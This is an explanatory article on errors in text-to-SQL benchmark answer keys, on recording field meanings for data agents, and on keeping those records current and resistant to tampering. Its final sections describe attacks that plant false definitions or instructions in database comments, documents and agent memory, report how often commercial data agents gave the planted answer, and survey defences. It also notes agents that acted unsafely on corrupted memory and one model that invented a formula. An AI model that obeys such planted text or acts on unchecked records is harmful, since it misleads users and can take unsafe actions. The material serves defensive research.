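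To choose the databases, the researchers changed one detail of each reference query at a time, such as a number, a column or a comparison sign. These near misses averaged 94 per query. The researchers then generated 1,000 random databases for each schema and kept a few that together distinguished as many near misses as possible from the original query. Testing on a single database left 5% of the near misses undetected. Testing on all 1,000 left less than 1%, and some of those turned out to mean the same as the original.

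Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, found reference queries whose correctness depended on the data. One left out the condition that a pet must be a dog, which made no difference in the sample database but would in others. They also re-examined the Spider questions that two leading systems had failed. People judged 87% of one system's failed queries to be correct, and 33% of the reference queries for those questions to be wrong.

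Later methods search directly for a database on which two queries return different results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) turns each pair of queries into a logic problem and uses a solver to look for such a database with at most five rows per table. The best of ten systems had matched the reference on 71.3% of the BIRD questions. SpotIt found a database that gave different results for 207 of that system's passing queries, which lowered the system's score to 57.8%.

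But many of the 207 queries were probably right. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the system's queries by hand and blamed the model for only 26% of the differences. Most of the others came from faulty reference queries. On 36 questions, all ten systems' queries differed from the reference query, which was at fault in 31 cases. Running two queries on more databases can reveal that they differ, but not which one uses the columns correctly.

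### Errors in the answer keys

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit so far. The researchers checked 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow with published reference queries. An agent first tested each reference answer by running its own queries on the database. Two of the researchers then checked every error it reported and looked for similar errors in other questions. They found faults in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider questions (62.8%). The Spider team has updated its reference queries since the version they audited.

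| Kind of fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't follow the question | 77 | 37 | Swapping latitude and longitude |
| The query misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 | Counting districts as schools |
| The query relies on wrong outside knowledge | 28 | 9 | Including kindergarten in "grades 1 through 12" |
| The question is ambiguous or doesn't specify the output | 78 | 18 | Two tables each have a diagnosis column |

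Some examples have more than one fault. The overall rates overstate how often people misread the data, because they include questions that only failed to specify a format. The second row matters most for interpreting schemas. It covers 31% of all the BIRD examples in the audit and 36% of all the Spider examples, and the people who made these mistakes had the schema in front of them.

In the California schools database, the discriminator column rtype marks each row as a school (S) or a district (another value). The benchmark's documentation describes the column as not useful, and the reference queries for at least five questions about schools don't use it. An agent that trusted the documentation would make the same mistake and be scored as correct.

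Jin and colleagues then took 100 random questions from the full BIRD development set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and reran 16 systems. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to a tie for first. Another system fell from second to eleventh. The correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With 16 systems, a correlation that low could easily be chance. Some of the change may have come from rewording 19 of the questions, which gave the systems clearer instructions, and 100 questions is a small sample for determining a system's exact rank.

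For six questions, the researchers also added rows to the database so that right and wrong queries would return different results. One question asked for the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted the lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "1:30" because it compares one character at a time. None of the original laps lasted ten minutes or more, so the mistake had no effect. After they added a lap of just over 11 minutes, a query that sorted the times as text no longer found the slowest lap.

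### Detecting such errors automatically

NL2SQL-BUGs measures how well models recognise incorrect queries. It has 1,019 correct examples and 999 incorrect ones, with errors grouped into nine categories and 31 subtypes. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified an average of 75% of the examples correctly, when guessing would get about half. They were much worse at identifying the specific error. When a query lacked a condition that the question only implied, such as excluding empty grades, the models identified that error in 0% to 14% of cases. These models are now old, but queries on undocumented fields often need this kind of unstated condition.

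NL2SQL-BUGs also used GPT-4o to look for errors in BIRD, and people confirmed errors in 106 questions, or 6.9%, compared with 52.8% in the later audit. The two studies covered different sets of questions and defined errors differently, but the method probably mattered too. GPT-4o saw only the question, the schema and the query, while the later agent could run queries and look at the data.

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) instead uses disagreement between models to find faulty reference queries. Four models from three companies each write a query for the same question. SALUS compares their queries and results with the reference, and learns which model to trust for which type of query. On 298 hand-checked BIRD questions, it found 154 of the 166 faulty references and wrongly flagged 15 of the 132 correct ones.

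The case for this method is a simple calculation. If each model is right with probability p and the models err independently, the chance that all K of them are wrong and still agree is at most

(1 − p)ᴷ.

If four models are each right 65% of the time and err independently, all four will be wrong 1.5% of the time. But their errors aren't independent when the same data misleads all of them. SALUS caught four of the seven faults that came from inconsistent data, such as two tables that give different numbers of posts for the same day. The agent from the earlier audit, which queries the database step by step, caught five. Seven faults are too few to rank the two methods, but consulting more models seems to be a poor substitute for looking at the data.

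SALUS also makes mistakes, so the share of questions it flags is not the true error rate. The SALUS team corrected for this with a standard formula:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

SALUS flagged 37.2% of the questions in the November 2025 version of BIRD. On a hand-checked sample, it detected 86% of the errors and raised false alarms on 9% of the correct answers. The estimated error rate is therefore (0.372 − 0.09) ÷ (0.86 − 0.09), or about 37%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%. A company could use the same formula to estimate what share of the definitions in its own catalog are wrong, after checking a random sample by hand.

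The team calculated that, with that many errors, two systems' scores on the BIRD development set must differ by about five percentage points before one system can reliably be called better. The top system therefore cannot reliably be ranked above the next 20. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that correcting a question affects each system independently, whereas similar systems would probably gain or lose together. BIRD's maintainers had already reviewed the set before releasing the November version, but 47 of the 68 faulty answers in the team's random sample remained unchanged in that version.

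## Keeping recorded meanings current and safe from tampering

An agent that has confirmed its interpretation of AMT against the ledger knows something that isn't in any document about PAYHIST. If it answers the question without recording what it learned, the next agent has to start again and may look only at a few recent rows. A bare note such as "AMT is in cents from 2012" isn't much better, because later users can't tell how far to trust it or what would make it wrong.

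### What to write down

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, which describes a system for coding agents, store each remembered fact with its time, its scope, and where it came from and on whose authority. Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOnto*, store the sources of every business definition and whether anyone has confirmed it. An overloaded field also needs its discriminator, its known exceptions and the events that should prompt a new check. With some invented details, the entry for AMT might be:

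| Item | PAYHIST.AMT |
|---|---|
| Rule | Whole dollars if POST_DT is before 1 January 2012; cents from that date, so divide by 100 |
| Discriminator | POST_DT |
| Evidence | Medians rise about a hundredfold in both cheque and branch rows; CONVERT-AMT routine; ledger matches overall and in each month from November 2011 to February 2012 |
| Origin of the ledger | Accountants fill it in from bank statements, not from PAYHIST |
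| Confirmed by | Accounts manager, 12 October 2026, for payments since 2010 |
| Exceptions | None found, but the program that wrote the early amounts is missing |
| Used by | Monthly revenue report; saved average payment of $139.50 |
| Check again if | A new program writes to PAYHIST, a month differs from the ledger by more than 1%, someone converts old rows, or the company accepts another currency |

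The agent should also record what it failed to find out. An entry for STAT that reads "7: unknown; no dictionary or program defines it" saves the next agent a search and discourages it from guessing.

### Where to keep it

| Place | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Column comment | Sits beside the column in the schema | Little room for evidence; a new comment overwrites the old one |
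| Data catalog | Holds the full entry, with its history | Queries run whether or not anyone has read it |
| Semantic layer | Gives every query the same formula | A wrong formula affects every query |
| Data contract | Commits the team that produces the data | Covers only what the parties wrote into it |
| Agent memory | Saves corrections as people make them | Often nobody reviews it |

*AI-Driven Generation of Data Contracts in Modern Data Engineering Systems* (2025) defines a data contract as a formal specification of a dataset's structure and meaning that its producer and users agree on. In practice, many contracts cover less. Those in *Shift schema drift left* (2026) check the names, order and nesting of fields and whether a field may be empty, but not valid ranges or allowed codes. Such a contract would not have caught the 2012 change in AMT's unit, because the field held whole numbers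 both before and after.

Agent memory, such as the memory layer in OpenAI's data agent, is the easiest place to save a correction, but agents don't always use what they have saved. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved memories included the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

A semantic layer is a maintained set of business definitions, each tied to physical columns. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, who work for Cube, a company that sells such software, distinguish two forms. One is a document in the model's prompt, which the model may misapply. The other is a program that turns requests for defined terms into SQL. In the second form, according to *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026),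 each entry keeps the description for the model apart from the exact expression for the database. For AMT, an entry could look like this:

```yaml
- name: payment_usd
  type: decimal
  description: Amount of the payment in US dollars
  expr: CASE WHEN POST_DT < DATE '2012-01-01'
        THEN AMT ELSE AMT / 100.0 END
```

It makes sense to keep the full entry in the catalog and generate the comment and the formula from it, because five copies edited separately will soon differ.

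### What semantic layers add

Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, compared a model that had only the schema with one that also had approved definitions, and with a system called GROUND. GROUND adds approved joins, conventions for ambiguous terms and the user's access limits, then checks each query with a program and sends faulty ones back. All three used Claude Opus 4.8. Pillai, who works for the car-services company Cox Automotive, wrote 100 questions about an invented car business and 40 about real US vehicle-safety complaints. The figures are the shares of queries that returned the right values:

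| System | Invented business | Real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 0% | 65% |
| Approved definitions | 50% | 68% |
| GROUND | 95% | 100% |

The zero is less surprising given that "service revenue" in the invented business counts only closed orders from retail customers at active dealers, a rule that appears nowhere in the schema. Definitions help most when the rule is impossible to guess, as with the unit of AMT. They added only three points on the real data, where the model could already answer most questions.

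Pillai attributes GROUND's further gain to enforcement, but the experiment can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of the extra information GROUND received. The model given only definitions wasn't told which dealers each user was allowed to see, so its answers often covered too many. GROUND got about 37 more of the 82 invented-business queries right, but its checker sent back only nine. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the prompt's contents, which made GROUND use five times as many tokens as the schema-only model.

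In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the two more carefully. Their agent could learn the physical names of tables and columns only from a program that compiled requests into SQL. They replaced this compiler with a lookup that returned the table and expression behind each business term. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, success on 197 BigQuery tasks rose from 64.8% to 83.1%. The lookup also did better in the other seven settings, though not always significantly. The compiler could join only tables with a direct link and could not express every query, so the agent spent its effort on partial results and then wrote the final SQL itself. A more capable compiler might have done better, and two of the four researchers work for a company, DAQUV. Still, the result favours letting an agent read the exact formula and write its own query, which a program can then check.

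The same experiment measured the effect of stale entries. The researchers replaced every table and column name in 30 databases with a meaningless code but left the old names in 213 of the layer's 2,312 descriptions (about 9%). The score of the agent with the compiler fell from 80.0% to 69.1%. It recovered to 79.0% when they corrected the descriptions, so the stale names accounted for about ten points of the drop. An outdated unit would be harder to notice than an outdated name.

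### RUBICON

RUBICON restricts the questions themselves. Wenz, Treutwein and colleagues (2026), in *RUBICON*, argue that full SQL and free choice of sources are both too much to entrust to a model on messy company data. Their query language makes the user name the source and the fields wanted, and leaves only the condition in plain English. A request for some of PAYHIST might read:

```
FIND POST_DT, AMT
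FROM Payments.PAYHIST
WHERE cheque payments made in 2011
```

A small adapter for each source translates the request and returns a table, and ordinary database operations join the tables. The model mainly interprets the last line.

The team tested RUBICON on seven questions, each of which combined two of five sources, such as a university's data warehouse and Wikipedia. RUBICON answered all seven, while two agent systems given only the questions answered none. One of these, a multi-agent system, then received a written plan that named the sources. It called the right sources every time but answered only two of the seven questions, although the paper's summary reports zero for all agents. Wenz and colleagues explain that its agents passed each other prose instead of tables, so the final step had to match names in running text.

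Seven questions is a very small test, and the comparison on plain questions may have been uneven, because even the beginner's form of RUBICON's language names the source. The team doesn't expect RUBICON to be as reliable when it has to plan from a whole question by itself, so to get this accuracy users must already know, or look up, where their data is. The restriction also can't supply a missing meaning. The request above returns AMT as stored, and the user still has to know that those amounts are in dollars.

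### When a meaning changes and the schema doesn't

A recorded meaning can become wrong without any change to the table's structure. Suppose that in 2027 the company starts using status 7 for payments on hold for a fraud check as well as for disputed ones. The column keeps its name, its type and its range of values. An agent can watch for such drift with regular checks:

| Check | What it catches in PAYHIST | What it misses |
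|---|---|---|
| New codes | A third value in TRN_CD | An old code with a new use |
| Conditional profiles | B rows with an unknown branch code; a sudden jump in the median of AMT | Small or gradual changes |
| Control totals | A month that no longer matches the ledger | Fields that don't affect the total, such as STAT |
| Totals of old rows | A sum before 2012 that is no longer 450,000 | Changes that affect only new rows |
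| Changes to programs | A new version of the program that fills the table | Clerks who start using a code differently |

The first check takes one query, which also has to allow for empty values:

```sql
SELECT TRN_CD, COUNT(*) AS row_count
FROM PAYHIST
WHERE TRN_CD NOT IN ('B', 'C') OR TRN_CD IS NULL
GROUP BY TRN_CD;
```

General-purpose monitors often check for cruder faults. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a system that warns when a processing step loses 30% of its rows or raises the share of nulls by 20 percentage points. The switch to cents in 2012 would have triggered neither warning. The system can also enforce ranges and lists of allowed codes, and a sensible upper limit on AMT would probably have caught the change.

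The new use of status 7 is much harder to detect. If 40 of the table's 10,000 payments have that status and the company takes about 480 payments a year, about two new payments a year will have it. A second use that doubles this to four would look like ordinary variation, since chance produces four or more in about one year in seven. No statistical check will detect the change soon. The company needs a rule that whoever gives a code a new use must update its entry, and the agent should ask the owner periodically, even when every check passes.

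When a check fails, the agent must find out whether the change was in how the data is recorded or in the business itself. If the meaning has changed, the agent should add a dated rule and keep the old one, which still applies to the old rows. It should also clearly mark replaced text, because searches return outdated versions of a fact, as they did in SynthCorp.

Before adopting a change to a definition, AgentOnto tests it with questions whose answers should change (correction checks) and questions whose answers should stay the same (retention checks). If PAYHIST began to hold dollars again in 2027, a correction check would compare January 2027 with the ledger, and a retention check would confirm that November 2011 still comes to $4,800. On two sets of public statistics, AgentOnto answered 87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 55.0% for the best alternative, but those results don't separate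 the effect of the checks from the rest of the system. A second model, not a person, also confirms the definitions that AgentOnto builds from its sources, so both models could misread the same document.

### How one wrong entry spreads

Suppose an agent saves "AMT is in cents" without the date. A second agent uses the entry to calculate an average payment of $94.95 and saves that too. A third uses the average to set a limit for unusual payments. All these records depend on the first mistake, even though they appear to support each other. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this error propagation.

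Peng and colleagues tested how a single bad record in an agent's memory affected its work on 150 coding tasks. With correct memory, the agent finished 80.7% of them correctly and safely. When the researchers corrupted one record, such as whether a branch of the code was protected, the figure fell to 38.7%, and the agent did something unsafe in 42.7% of the tasks. Deleting the record made the agent safer but raised correct outcomes only to 45.3%, because the agent needed the information. In a second experiment, the bad record stayed in memory through a series of tasks, and the agent succeeded on 1.0% of the later ones, compared with 91.7% when the record was correct. The researchers chose records that mattered to the task, so an average mistake would do less harm.

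Agents often fail to question such records. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) traced 115 failures of coding agents to stored memory and found that agents tended to treat it as a solution without reassessing it for the current task. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that an outdated memory can influence an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. Reminders help only a little. When Peng and colleagues told the agent to refresh its information, it did so in 105 of 150 tasks and got 42.0% right.

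StateWise did much better by identifying the records that affect each action. Before the agent acts, it changes or removes one record at a time and checks whether the proposed action changes. It then verifies the records that affected the action, by inspecting the system or asking the developer, and saves any correction with its history. This raised correct outcomes to 93.3%, and later tasks succeeded 92.7% of the time. The developers in the test were simulated, and each task had only one bad record.

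Conclusions that people or agents have drawn from an entry can remain wrong after the entry is corrected, so they need correcting too. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected a false entry in an agent's memory but left an outdated conclusion drawn from it. The agent then answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 99.6% once they also removed the conclusion.

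To find such conclusions, an agent has to record what each one rests on. Chae and colleagues had a model list only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these links from a corrected fact reached only about half of everything derived from it, but at least 95% of the conclusions that had become wrong. The same number of randomly chosen links reached about two-thirds of them. Recording only the material links works when a conclusion has more support than it needs. The average payment is supported only by the reading of AMT, so the "used by" line has to record its link to that entry.

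### Deliberate manipulation

The wrong entries discussed so far have been honest mistakes. But anyone who can edit the comments, documents, text stored in the tables or saved corrections can also deliberately mislead an agent that relies on them. They might write a false definition, or insert an instruction in the hope that the agent will obey text it was only supposed to read.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested six systems, four of them open-source and two commercial services, from Databricks and from Google's BigQuery. They describe eight weaknesses in three layers:

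| Layer | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | No rule for which source wins a conflict; no check on where content came from |
| Execution | Very expensive queries; different tools that give different results; analyses with no stopping point |
| Policy | Rules forgotten in long sessions; connections with excessive access; harmless answers that reveal a secret when combined |

In 3,075 tests, every system showed at least five of the eight weaknesses. The first weakness was the most serious. When the researchers planted evidence that conflicted with the truth, the two commercial services gave the planted answer, or something close to it, in 80% to 88% of the tests. Each of these rates comes from 25 tests. The researchers also gave BigQuery the planted evidence as plain text, which bypassed one of its usual processing steps.

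False statements in database fields, such as comments and notes, misled agents less often, in 24% of the tests on Databricks and 8% on BigQuery. Wang and colleagues explain that agents often don't read such fields during ordinary analysis, which means they may overlook accurate comments as well.

Changing the model reduced one risk but, in one case, increased another. In one open-source system, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with any of three other models cut the success rate of one kind of conflicting evidence from 52% to between 8% and 12%. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a related kind succeeded in 44% of tests, up from 36%.

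### Defences and their limits

One defence is to treat retrieved text as data rather than instructions. The agent's software can mark a comment or document as quoted material and instruct the model to give nothing inside it any authority. The model still reads the quoted material together with its own instructions and may confuse the two. Marking also doesn't help against a false definition, because it contains no instruction for the model to refuse.

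Recording a statement's provenance (who wrote it, when and where) lets the agent prefer the accountants' ledger to an anonymous file. Wang and colleagues recommend that systems rank their sources explicitly instead of leaving the choice to the model. But a genuine record from a trusted author can be out of date. In Peng and colleagues' series of tasks, a method that screened memories by origin did no better on later tasks than the agent with the corrupted record. An attacker may also take over a trusted account. Rosetta's scale of evidence ranks a person's approval highest, so a forged approval would carry the most weight.

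Requiring independent sources for a recorded meaning makes it harder to manipulate, provided no one person can edit them all. A comment, a catalog entry and a semantic-layer formula may agree only because somebody copied one into the others. For AMT, the ledger is an independent second source, because falsifying both would require access to the accounts as well as the database. STAT has no such second source, and the only evidence for its meaning may be one person's statement.

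Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage if someone deceives it. An agent that only answers questions doesn't need permission to change records, and it should see only what the person asking is allowed to see. Ahmed used the 21 synthetic questions mentioned earlier to test access checks outside the language model. Access violations fell from seven to zero, while answer accuracy stayed at 90%. Such checks can't stop an agent from misreading data it is allowed to see. Permission to edit definitions should also be limited. An agent that reads documents from outside the company should be able to propose a change to the AMT entry but not approve it.

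The decision to act should depend on something the text can't alter. For example, a program could refuse any update to PAYHIST unless the data's owner has approved it through a separate system, regardless of any prior approval claimed in a document. In Pillai's results, the rules that GROUND's program enforced, on required filters and access, held in every run with four different models. The program left it to the model to decline to calculate an undefined figure, and even Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula for year-over-year change in all three runs. But a program will also enforce a wrong rule. If somebody approves a layer that wrongly records every amount as being in cents, the program will reject the correct query.

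Human approval also has a drawback, since it can leave many tasks unfinished. In Peng and colleagues' tests with false records, asking for approval before each action prevented all unsafe actions, but the agent completed only 23.2% of the tasks that required an action. Adding the agent's reasons to the request raised this to 29.6%. A misled agent will give its approver misleading reasons, so a request to change AMT should also show the ledger's totals, which the approver can compare with the predicted result.
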